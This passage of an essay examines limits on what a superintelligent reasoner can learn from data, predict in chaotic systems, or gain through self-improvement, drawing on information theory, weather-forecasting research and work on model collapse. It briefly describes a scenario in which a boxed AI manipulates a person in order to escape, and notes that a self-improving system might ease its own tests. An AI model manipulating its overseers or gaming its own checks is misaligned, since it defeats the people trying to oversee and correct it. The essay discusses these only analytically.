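Real experiments can also give wrong answers. A yes-or-no experiment that is wrong 10% of the time provides at most 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the same as the witness who is right nine times in ten. Dividing 19.93 by 0.531 gives 37.5, so any strategy needs at least about 38 such experiments on average to reliably identify one hypothesis in a million.

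Intelligence makes a large difference to how many experiments a reasoner needs above this minimum. A simple method is to ask each of the twenty halving questions 11 times and accept the majority answer. This takes 220 experiments and finds the right hypothesis about 99.4% of the time. A better method updates the probability of every hypothesis after each result, then asks a question that splits the total probability in half. It wastes few experiments on points that are already clear, so the number it needs is much closer to 38. A brilliant experimenter might therefore need only a fifth as many experiments as one using the simple method, but even unlimited intelligence would hardly reduce the number further.

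To go below 38, the experimenter has to change the problem:

| Starting point | Fewest experiments |
|---|---|
| A million hypotheses, 10% errors | 38 |
| A million hypotheses, 1% errors | 22 |
| A thousand hypotheses, 10% errors | 19 |
| A thousand hypotheses, 1% errors | 11 |

Better equipment reduces errors, and background knowledge reduces the number of plausible hypotheses. An experiment with more than two outcomes can also provide more than one bit. Running experiments in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number required. It may increase that number, because the experimenter can't use early results to choose later experiments.

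Thinking more about the results doesn't lower the minimum, since no calculation can add information about the hypotheses to the data (a theorem called the data-processing inequality). Thinking helps in other ways, such as suggesting a better experiment or showing that a hypothesis contradicts something already known. In mathematics, the obstacle may be computation rather than missing data, since the axioms already settle every provable statement.

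### Why trials need thousands of people

Suppose doctors want to know whether a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 8%. They usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that is. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates, and the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. With 3,200 people per group, the doctors expect 320 heart attacks without the drug and 256 with it. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 23, much less than the expected 64. With 320 people per group, they expect a difference of about 6, and chance typically shifts it by about 7. Smaller effects need much larger trials. Telling a 10% heart attack rate from a 9% rate takes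 about 13,500 people per group.

If the doctors initially consider rates of 8% and 10% equally likely for patients on the drug, each patient's outcome provides only about 0.0009 bits of information about which rate is right. The hospital may store gigabytes of scans for the same patient, but most of that data is irrelevant to this question.

A superintelligence that ran this trial would need about as many patients as anyone else, but it might design a better trial. It could enroll patients at higher risk. If the drug cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, a 50% risk would fall to 40%, and about 385 people per group would be enough. The superintelligence could also measure something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol, but it would then need good evidence that the change in cholesterol prevents heart attacks.

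### The falling apple

People disagree about how much a reasoner could learn from ordinary observations. The best-known optimistic claim comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that also makes an argument. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half. The people of Earth, who are cleverer than we are, study the pattern for years and conclude that it is a picture of a world with different physics. They work out most of that world's laws of motion from two more pictures, which arrive ten years apart. The senders are rather slow aliens who don't realize how much they have revealed.

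Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. A new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he objects when people assume that because a limit exists, it must be near the scale they are used to.

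The computational physicist and blogger titotal replied in 2023 by investigating what the frames would reveal. A few frames might be enough to show that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object and that it accelerates steadily. After that, each new frame adds very little, because the reasoner could already predict most of it. More pixels don't necessarily help either, just as an expensive camera with its lens cap on records no more about the room than a cheap one.

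The video would also be poor evidence for Newton's theory, which says that all masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side don't visibly move towards each other. The attraction between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, because the calculation leaves out the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such a weak force.

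Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. General relativity is even harder to detect, because its predictions for an apple falling near the Earth differ from Newton's by at most about one part in a billion. Astronomers found evidence for it in Mercury's orbit, which drifts 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and in starlight that bends slightly as it passes the Sun.

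### Bits that tell theories apart

We can make titotal's point exact by separating the bits a camera records from the bits that help us choose between two theories. If theory A gives an observation probability P(A) and theory B gives it P(B), the observation provides log₂ (P(A)/P(B)) bits of evidence for A over B. An observation that is eight times as probable under A as under B therefore provides 3 bits. If it is equally probable under both, it provides no evidence either way, even if it is an image containing millions of bits.

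Suppose the shortest program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, halves a program's starting probability for each extra bit of length, so general relativity starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. Video frames that both theories predict equally well don't change that ratio. General relativity would be "under consideration" only in the sense that Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some probability, even before the first frame.

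Yudkowsky could reply that the frames contain indirect evidence. An apple's colour and firmness depend on how atoms work, and perhaps few simple sets of laws produce worlds that contain apples. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could search through those laws, and general relativity might be among the likeliest. titotal answers that the two images in the post, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that sees only a few frames has to take seriously that they may come from a simple simulation. Nobody can calculate how much indirect evidence the frames contain, because doing so would require the unlimited computing power that the argument assumes.

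I think titotal is right about three frames, at least for any reasoner that someone could build. Yudkowsky's more general point, that people make poor use of their data, has better support. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915. *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611* (Gorelik, 2023) describes a route to Newton's law that Galileo could have taken with the knowledge and skills he had. Newton published the law in 1687. In both cases, a better reasoner might have saved decades without any new measurements.

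But these examples relied on careful astronomical measurements, not casual observations of fruit. Choosing what to measure is much of the work of discovering a law. In the online discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, people considered whether a program that had found physical laws in data supported Yudkowsky's claim. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky said it didn't, calling it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Another objection was that the researchers had told the program to look for conserved quantities and had chosen the situation because it had some.

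titotal acknowledges that a real AI would have far more data than a few frames. Today's systems learn from libraries of text, which include the results of centuries of experiments. They can use those results without repeating the work, but for a question that no existing data bear on, they need a new experiment.

### Chaos

Some predictions are hard even when we know the relevant laws. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Extending a useful forecast from 10 days to 100 would require measurements about 10²⁷ times more precise.

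Pinball is a simpler example. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculates that uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, and is as large as a disk. A player whose measurements were a thousand times more precise could predict only four more bounces.

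*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this to a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics prevents it from knowing both a particle's position and its speed perfectly, so some error always remains for chaos to amplify. This limits how well even such a mind can predict, and for pinball the limit is low. Unlike the limits on computation, this one applies even to a reasoner that does every calculation perfectly.

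Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January.

### Is there a limit to weather forecasts?

In ordinary chaos, better measurements can always extend a forecast a little further. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that forecasts of the atmosphere have a fixed limit. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger and larger features. Suppose errors take five days to spread from weather systems 500 kilometres wide to those 1,000 kilometres wide, and each time the widths are halved, this step takes a third less time. The steps then take 5 days, 3.3 days, 2.2 days and so on, and their total never exceeds 15 days. Measuring ever smaller features would therefore extend the forecast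 by less and less, and never beyond 15 days.

The usual figure for this horizon is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model was too simple to give a reliable figure. More realistic simulations have put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. Encyclopedia.pub cites an estimate of 20 to 22 days for Indian monsoon rainfall.

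AI weather models offered a new way to test this. They learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they need so little computing power that researchers can run far more experiments. Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model trained on 39 years of data, with ICON, a conventional physics-based model. They started each model from five slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 and measured how far apart the winds in the five forecasts drifted over three days. The initial differences matched the errors in current measurements in one experiment and were a thousand times smaller in another.

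With realistic errors, the two models roughly agreed. With tiny errors, ICON's forecasts separated extremely quickly at first, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but Pangu's still separated at nearly the same slow rate. After three days, the measure of spread was about 100,000 times smaller for Pangu than for ICON. Taken at face value, Pangu's results implied that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

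A larger study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tested six AI models on 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of initial error. As the initial error shrank, the forecast horizon of ICON, a physics-based model, levelled off at 12 to 13 days, although this figure depends on how much error a user will tolerate. Some AI models showed no limit. Others, such as GraphCast at about 15 days, appeared to have one, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. Two models lost their rapid early error growth when the researchers ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

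### Forecasts that know the answer

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, to look for starting conditions that would have produced accurate forecasts. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather measurements.

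The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days, and every one of the 732 improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted over 32 days, the predictions remained useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than chance for 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that no starting conditions should work this well if small errors that grow quickly made forecasts beyond two weeks impossible. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought.

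Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome. It could also be compensating for flaws in GraphCast instead of finding the true state of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu, the average improvement peaked at 21%, on day four, while GraphCast's error on that day had fallen by 62%.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the original starting conditions and adjusted GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had, so a better fit doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the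 two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. The accepted changes are more likely to be real corrections to the measurements, but Pangu learned from much the same data as GraphCast and may share some of its flaws.

### Why AI models miss the butterfly

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the AI models' errors grow slowly because the training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn a smoother atmosphere. They tested this on a simple artificial system devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. The same kind of network trained on the full data showed rapid error growth, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

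Pangu, which comes in versions that move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours, showed the same trade-off. Switching from 24-hour to 1-hour steps produced something like the butterfly effect but shortened the useful forecast from 9.3 days to 2.0.

They also trained models to work out past weather from present weather. Friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier weather, so small errors grow very quickly when a detailed physical model runs backwards in time. The AI model still produced useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This suggests that the atmosphere it has learned is smoother than the real one, so an AI model that shows no forecasting limit is weak evidence that the real atmosphere has none.

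The physics-based models aren't direct evidence about the atmosphere either, since they partly approximate small-scale processes. I would guess that a limit exists and lies between two weeks and a little over a month, but the experiments so far don't settle it. Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, forecasters would still have to find the right starting conditions without knowing the outcome.

Weather forecasting shows that a claimed limit may apply to only one method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models need about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched today's weather across a large area. Neural networks don't need such a match because they can combine patterns from different times and places. The 2015 theorem about matrix multiplication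 was likewise a limit on one method.

### Controlling what no one can predict

A remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann suggests another way to deal with chaos: predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A broom balanced upright on a still hand will fall, and nobody can predict in which direction. But a person who keeps watching the broom and moving their hand can hold it up for as long as they like without predicting more than a moment ahead.

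Control works when the controller can observe the system and correct it before errors grow too large. In the simplest case, the controller needs at least one bit of information each time the error would otherwise double. A one-metre broom's tilt doubles in about a fifth of a second, so about five bits per second could be enough, provided the corrections come quickly. A pencil's tilt doubles in about 0.07 seconds, which is too fast for most people but not for a machine. Extra speed gives the machine a large advantage here, even though it can't predict the pencil's motion any better than a person can.

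The atmosphere is much harder to control. An enormous number of different disturbances can grow in it at once, and a controller would have to observe and counteract all the important ones. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a small push can eventually have a large effect, but the controller has to predict that effect to choose the right push. It can therefore steer the weather deliberately only within the forecasting horizon. Control is also harder when other people are trying to change the weather in a different way.

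Often the easiest solution is to avoid depending on the unpredictable process. A farmer who doesn't know when it will rain, for example, can build a reservoir. A commenter in the discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that control usually means staying out of situations that require genius to escape. Another, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, says that a capable AI would solve problems with plans that don't rely on such predictions. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do, but denies that those limits would stop it from outsmarting people. Human planners face the same limit on prediction and are likely to fall further short of it.

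Chaos is a better objection to stories in which an AI foresees everything. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends as the AI planned. If human brains are partly chaotic, as AI Impacts thinks, no intelligence could reliably plan such a chain from a single remark. An AI that could keep talking to the person would not need to plan the whole chain in advance, because it could adjust what it said to their responses.

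## Can a system improve by learning from its own output?

An AI that trains only on its own output collects no new data about the world, but it can still improve. A chess program has gone from random moves to superhuman play by studying only its own games. Information theory limits what a system can gain this way, and some people conclude that a self-improving system cut off from outside information would soon stall. But the theorems count information as already known if unlimited computing could derive it, so they are consistent with the chess program's improvement.

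### What processing cannot add

The data-processing inequality concerns a chain of three quantities. An unknown fact W affects some data X, and someone calculates Y from X without any other access to W. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. So Y never reveals more about W than X did, and making random choices along the way doesn't help.

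For example, the witness who is right nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits about which drawer holds the letter. If a detective writes a 300-page analysis of the testimony, a colleague who reads only the analysis also gets at most 0.53 bits. A similar limit applies to an AI that reads a library and writes a million new texts for its successor. If nothing in the library helps to date a particular battle, the new texts can't help either.

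Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that produces an object, obeys a similar rule. If a program f turns x into f(x), then K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant, because we can produce f(x) by first producing x and then running f. This limits a deterministic program that keeps rewriting itself without any input:

1. Anyone who has the first version can produce version t by running the process and stopping it after t rewrites.
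2. A description of version t therefore needs only the first version, some fixed instructions and the number t.
3. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends.
4. So after t rewrites, the program's complexity has grown by at most about log₂ t bits.

A million rewrites can add about 20 bits to a program. A program that had rewritten itself every second since the Big Bang could have gained about 59 bits, equivalent to seven letters of text. The added bits only record when to stop the process.

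### The argument that self-improvement must stall

Mahoney's mailing-list post *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008) asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in which the agents get no outside help. He excluded genetic algorithms, in which an outside test selects the fittest random variants, and agents that receive outside information about how to improve. In his formal version, as Yampolskiy describes it, each program in an endless sequence writes the next, and each does better than the last at a fixed numerical goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain only very little knowledge in practice, even if recursive self-improvement is possible in theory.

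Experience once seemed to show that self-improvement was limited. So many early learning programs stopped improving at a disappointingly low level that some AI researchers called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

The bound is correct, but the argument also depends on the assumption that a program must become more complex to become more capable. This is true of some abilities. Legg proved that a predictor that can eventually learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, so a closed system can't turn itself into a much more general predictor in this sense. But the assumption is false for most purposes. *Complexity and Intelligence* warns that the word "complexity" suggests a huge machine with countless gears, which isn't what the mathematical term means.

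A commenter in the online discussion *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a universal program, which can run any other program from a description, has a small, fixed complexity. The commenter thinks the argument then reduces to the claim that building new machines is pointless because a machine can build only those it could already simulate. But the new machine may run much faster than the simulation, and switching to a faster method adds almost no complexity.

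### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself, trained a neural network to predict good moves and the eventual winner, and used the improved network to play the next games. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

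*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it "is clearly missing the mark" to say AlphaZero learned little or nothing. AlphaZero's network holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, which no practical observer could have worked out from the rules alone. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, it still learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess and the training program are both short and, together with the starting number for the random choices, determine the final network. The rules also determine the best move in every position, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would know perfect play as soon as it knew the rules.

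The same thing happens when someone multiplies two large prime numbers and announces the product. The product determines the primes, so a person who later learns the primes gains zero bits of information in the usual sense. But if nobody can factor the product, learning the primes might let that person read encrypted messages.

AlphaZero's self-play is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Computation can make the consequences of known facts usable, but facts that don't follow from anything the system has must come from outside. For example, AlphaZero could play a billion more games against itself without learning who the world chess champion is, because the rules of chess don't determine that.

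### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information, "epiplexity", that depends on how much computing the observer can do. Suppose someone wants to send a large dataset in as few bits as possible. They can send a program P that captures the patterns, followed by the details that P fails to predict. The expected total is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and E denotes an average. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the one with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that looks random to an observer with that much time.

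A string that repeats "01" forever has low epiplexity because a tiny program can produce it. A record of coin tosses also has low epiplexity, since it contains no pattern to learn, but its time-bounded entropy is high. The output of a secure random-number generator looks like the coin tosses. If the generator stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million bits, the output's ordinary entropy is only 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits for an observer who can't find the key. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure generators exist. So a deterministic program can create information for a limited observer, although in this case the information is useless noise.

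It can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, in which a row of 0s and 1s changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules and eight bits can specify any of them. Given a random row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later.

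| Rule | What the models learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The whole pattern, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Almost nothing | High | Low |
| 54 | More and more as training continued | Medium | High |

The three programs are equally short and do the same amount of work, but only rule 54, which produces patterns that move across the row and collide in regular ways, gave the models much to learn. A self-training system therefore has to find processes whose results are neither trivial nor too hard to predict, rather than just produce more data. Finzi and colleagues advise against transformations that a short, fast program can undo, because those create little new information for the observer.

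A learner can acquire a method that the process generating its data never used. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant clues, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. In a similar experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The models received the table with some entries hidden. They learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence, which the program never had to do because it had the full table.

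The order of the data matters too. Records of human chess games were harder to predict but had higher epiplexity when they gave the final position before the moves. Models trained on records in this order later judged which side was ahead more accurately than models trained on the usual order, and did equally well at chess puzzles.

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't measure how useful data are, because a model may learn a great deal of structure that doesn't help with a particular task. More computing can also reduce epiplexity. When models for rule 54 had enough computing to work through the steps one by one, they apparently switched to the short, exact rule and no longer relied on moving patterns. The theory also establishes far less than the experiments suggest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the paper proves only that some data have an epiplexity that grows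 with the logarithm of their size, which is very little. The researchers estimate epiplexity from how much a neural network's errors fall during training. Their simpler method isn't rigorous and usually gives figures several times higher than their stricter one, though the two tend to rank datasets in the same order.

### Copying yourself

AlphaZero improved because the rules of chess decided who won each game. A language model that trains on its own text has no such help unless someone adds it. Suppose a model with output probabilities Q generates text, and a successor R trains to predict that text. The successor's average loss is

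H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the text and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. Training can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, so imitation gives the system no reason to get better.

In practice the copy is worse, because a finite sample misses rare outputs. In a simple model, each generation draws N samples from the previous one and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. If variety is measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, each generation keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/N of it. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37% of the variety is left after 1,000 generations and less than 1% after 5,000. The loss per generation shrinks as the variety does, but eventually only one output remains.

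In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed something similar with real neural networks and called it "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. Given the start of a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When each generation also trained on a tenth of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

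Developers usually add generated text to their real data rather than replacing it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this avoids collapse. In a simple statistical model, they showed that if each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's.

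### How much outside data is enough?

Outside data does not always have to make up some minimum share of the training. Suppose a model starts with the wrong probabilities. At each step, it replaces a share a of them with the correct ones and keeps the rest, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a.

If the outside share at step s is 1/(s + 1), the error that remains is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × s/(s + 1) = 1/(s + 1)

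which shrinks towards zero, even though the outside share does too. If the share is 1/(s + 1)², the error that remains is (s + 2)/(2(s + 1)), which never falls below half:

| Step | Outside share 1/(s + 1) | Error left | Outside share 1/(s + 1)² | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 50.05% |

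The outcome depends on how much correction the model receives over its whole history, not the share at any one time. The shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … eventually add up to more than any fixed number, while the shares 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … never add up to more than 0.65.

This model is much simpler than training a neural network. It assumes that the outside probabilities never change and that the learner can copy them exactly. With finite samples, the number per step must also grow fast enough that chance errors become small compared with the correction. A learner trained this way can only approach its source, so if the outside data are human writing, it gets closer to writing as well as people do but can't surpass them.

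### A test outside the loop

To get better than its source, a system needs a way to tell good output from bad. In a small 2026 experiment, researchers gave a program the first eight bits of each of 48 sequences and 14 rounds per sequence to find the rule behind it. The rules were drawn from a collection of 11,250.

| How the program got a new bit each round | Later bits predicted correctly | Rules found | Average rounds needed |
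|---|---|---|---|
| From its own best guess | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| From the true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| From the true sequence, where it was most uncertain | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

In the averages, a puzzle the program never solved counts as 15 rounds. Learning from its own guesses left the program barely better than a coin toss. Yet in all three versions its beliefs agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so checking its own consistency couldn't have revealed the problem. Choosing good questions also helped. Picking one rule out of 11,250 equally likely ones takes about 13.5 bits, and the program started with eight, so five or six more is close to the minimum.

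The true bits in this experiment are ordinary data, but an outside test can take other forms. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs however confident the system is, and timing a rewritten program shows whether it runs faster. In both cases the system can generate all the candidates itself. Chen and colleagues rank such signals from strongest to weakest, with formal verifiers at the top and a system's assessment of itself at the bottom. They found in their survey that stronger signals went with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Training on a system's own output works where computers can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and works less well where they can't.

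### Can a model be its own judge?

A model can learn from its own answers without outside help if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Suppose it answers 30% of questions correctly and, on review, accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. About 79% of the accepted answers are correct, so a successor trained on them could do much better. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the model could already recognise correct answers, and training only makes that ability easier to use.

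The improvement depends on how well the model judges its own answers. If it accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, 30% of the accepted answers are correct, the same share as before filtering, and the successor gains nothing. If it consistently accepts a particular mistake more often than other answers, each generation will make that mistake more often and keep accepting it.

Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that without outside feedback, language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Later work suggests that reviewing their own work without such feedback helps models more with explicit requirements, such as a word limit, than with open-ended reasoning. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, revising a draft improved fluency and style more than accuracy. The revisions moved the text towards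 the reviser's habits instead of fixing the draft's errors. Most new systems therefore base their criticism on external checks, such as running the code or searching for sources.

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that predicts by a weighted vote of all programs. Such a vote can never do much worse than any method included in it, so if language models already approximate Solomonoff induction, as some researchers have argued, that would be a reason to trust their judgement about patterns. In 2026, researchers tested 26 language models for this guarantee. They compared the models' predictions of sequences made up of three different digits with those of a simple method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A weighted vote that gave the simple method 10% of the weight could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. On their worst sequence of 24 digits, all 26 models fell further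 behind, by 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst. Guessing evenly among the three digits would give a total loss of only 38 bits, so the worst model must have given very low probabilities to some digits that appeared.

The test has important limits. A vote could give the simple method less than 10% of the weight and still have a guarantee, though a looser one. On sequences extended to 256 digits, three of the best models settled at about 7 to 13 bits behind, which is consistent with a looser guarantee, while three others kept falling further back. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems are thought to have. The models also had to predict bare digits without reasoning or tools, and adding a space after each digit changed some of the other results considerably. The test therefore gives little reason to doubt that a complete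 AI system could find such patterns, for instance by writing a program to search for them.

Using a second model as the judge may not solve the problem. In the same tests, models from the same family tended to make more similar errors than models from different families, with an average correlation of 0.47 versus 0.29. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing other results, so it is only suggestive, but it is a reason to prefer a judge from a different family.

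### Self-play beyond games

Some developers have tried to extend self-play from chess to language models. One model, the proposer, invents problems, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. In the most extreme version, training starts with an existing language model and uses no further human examples. The proposer has to invent problems of the right difficulty, because the solver learns nothing from problems it always solves or problems far beyond its ability.

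*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) used epiplexity to measure how much solver models could learn from problems generated by proposer models. Stronger proposers generally produced problems with more learnable information. But if the solver didn't improve too, it could learn less from a more capable proposer's problems. Reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward wasn't enough on its own to keep the model improving over many rounds. These experiments were preliminary and used fairly small models, so they don't show that larger systems would stall too.

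*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) applies the same measure to choosing and generating training data. Other ways of designing a good sequence of lessons often require trial runs that take a lot of compute, whereas a steady fall in a model's errors suggests it is still finding structure. Such a measure could help a system avoid wasting time on noise or material it has already learned. It can't show whether what the system learns is true, because an invented world with consistent rules could also have high epiplexity.

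Nobody knows how little outside information is enough for open-ended improvement. A page of rules was enough for chess, because the rules determine the result of every game a system can play. In science, a system would also have to choose what to measure and revise its tests as it learned more, and it might make the tests easier to pass without detecting it. Some questions need new data however good the tests are. For example, nobody can write rules that determine whether an untried drug prevents heart attacks, so a system would have to wait for results from patients.

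## Can a program prove that its successor is better?

Tests can mislead a self-improving system, especially one that can change its own tests. A proof that a change is an improvement would be more reliable. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after finding such a proof. Theorems about provability limit this approach, and the self-modifying systems built since then rely on tests instead.

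### The Gödel machine

At the start, a Gödel machine contains an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for scoring how well the machine does over its lifetime. (Including the machine's own code isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.) The machine then works as follows:

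1. While the problem solver deals with the environment, the proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. It divides its time among them much as Levin search does, giving more to shorter programs.
2. Each of these programs can propose a rewrite of the machine's code. It then tries to prove that making the rewrite at a stated moment gives higher expected utility than continuing to search.
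3. If it succeeds and the moment hasn't passed, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to search, which stops it from taking the first small gain it finds. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and completes one task an hour. One rewrite would double its speed but delete the proof searcher. If searching for another 100 hours would lead to a rewrite that completes ten tasks an hour, waiting would yield 100 + 900 × 10 = 9,100 tasks, compared with 2,000 for the first rewrite. The claim that the first rewrite is better than continuing to search is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

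Schmidhuber calls the resulting rewrites "globally optimal", but they are optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the original proof searcher. If the axioms describe the world incorrectly, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Some proofs should be easy. Doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher clearly saves more time than installing the new code takes, and the machine can prove this without calculating either utility exactly. In this respect the design improves on Hutter's fastest algorithm, whose proof searcher never changes.

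### Useful changes without proofs

Many rewrites are useful, but the machine could not find a proof that they are. Gödel's theorem applies to the machine's axioms, and Schmidhuber notes that in some specially constructed environments the machine could never prove any rewrite useful.

In other cases a proof exists but takes too long to find, because the proof searcher has the same kind of enormous constant factor as Levin search. An earlier rewrite could speed up the search, but the machine would have to find that rewrite first.

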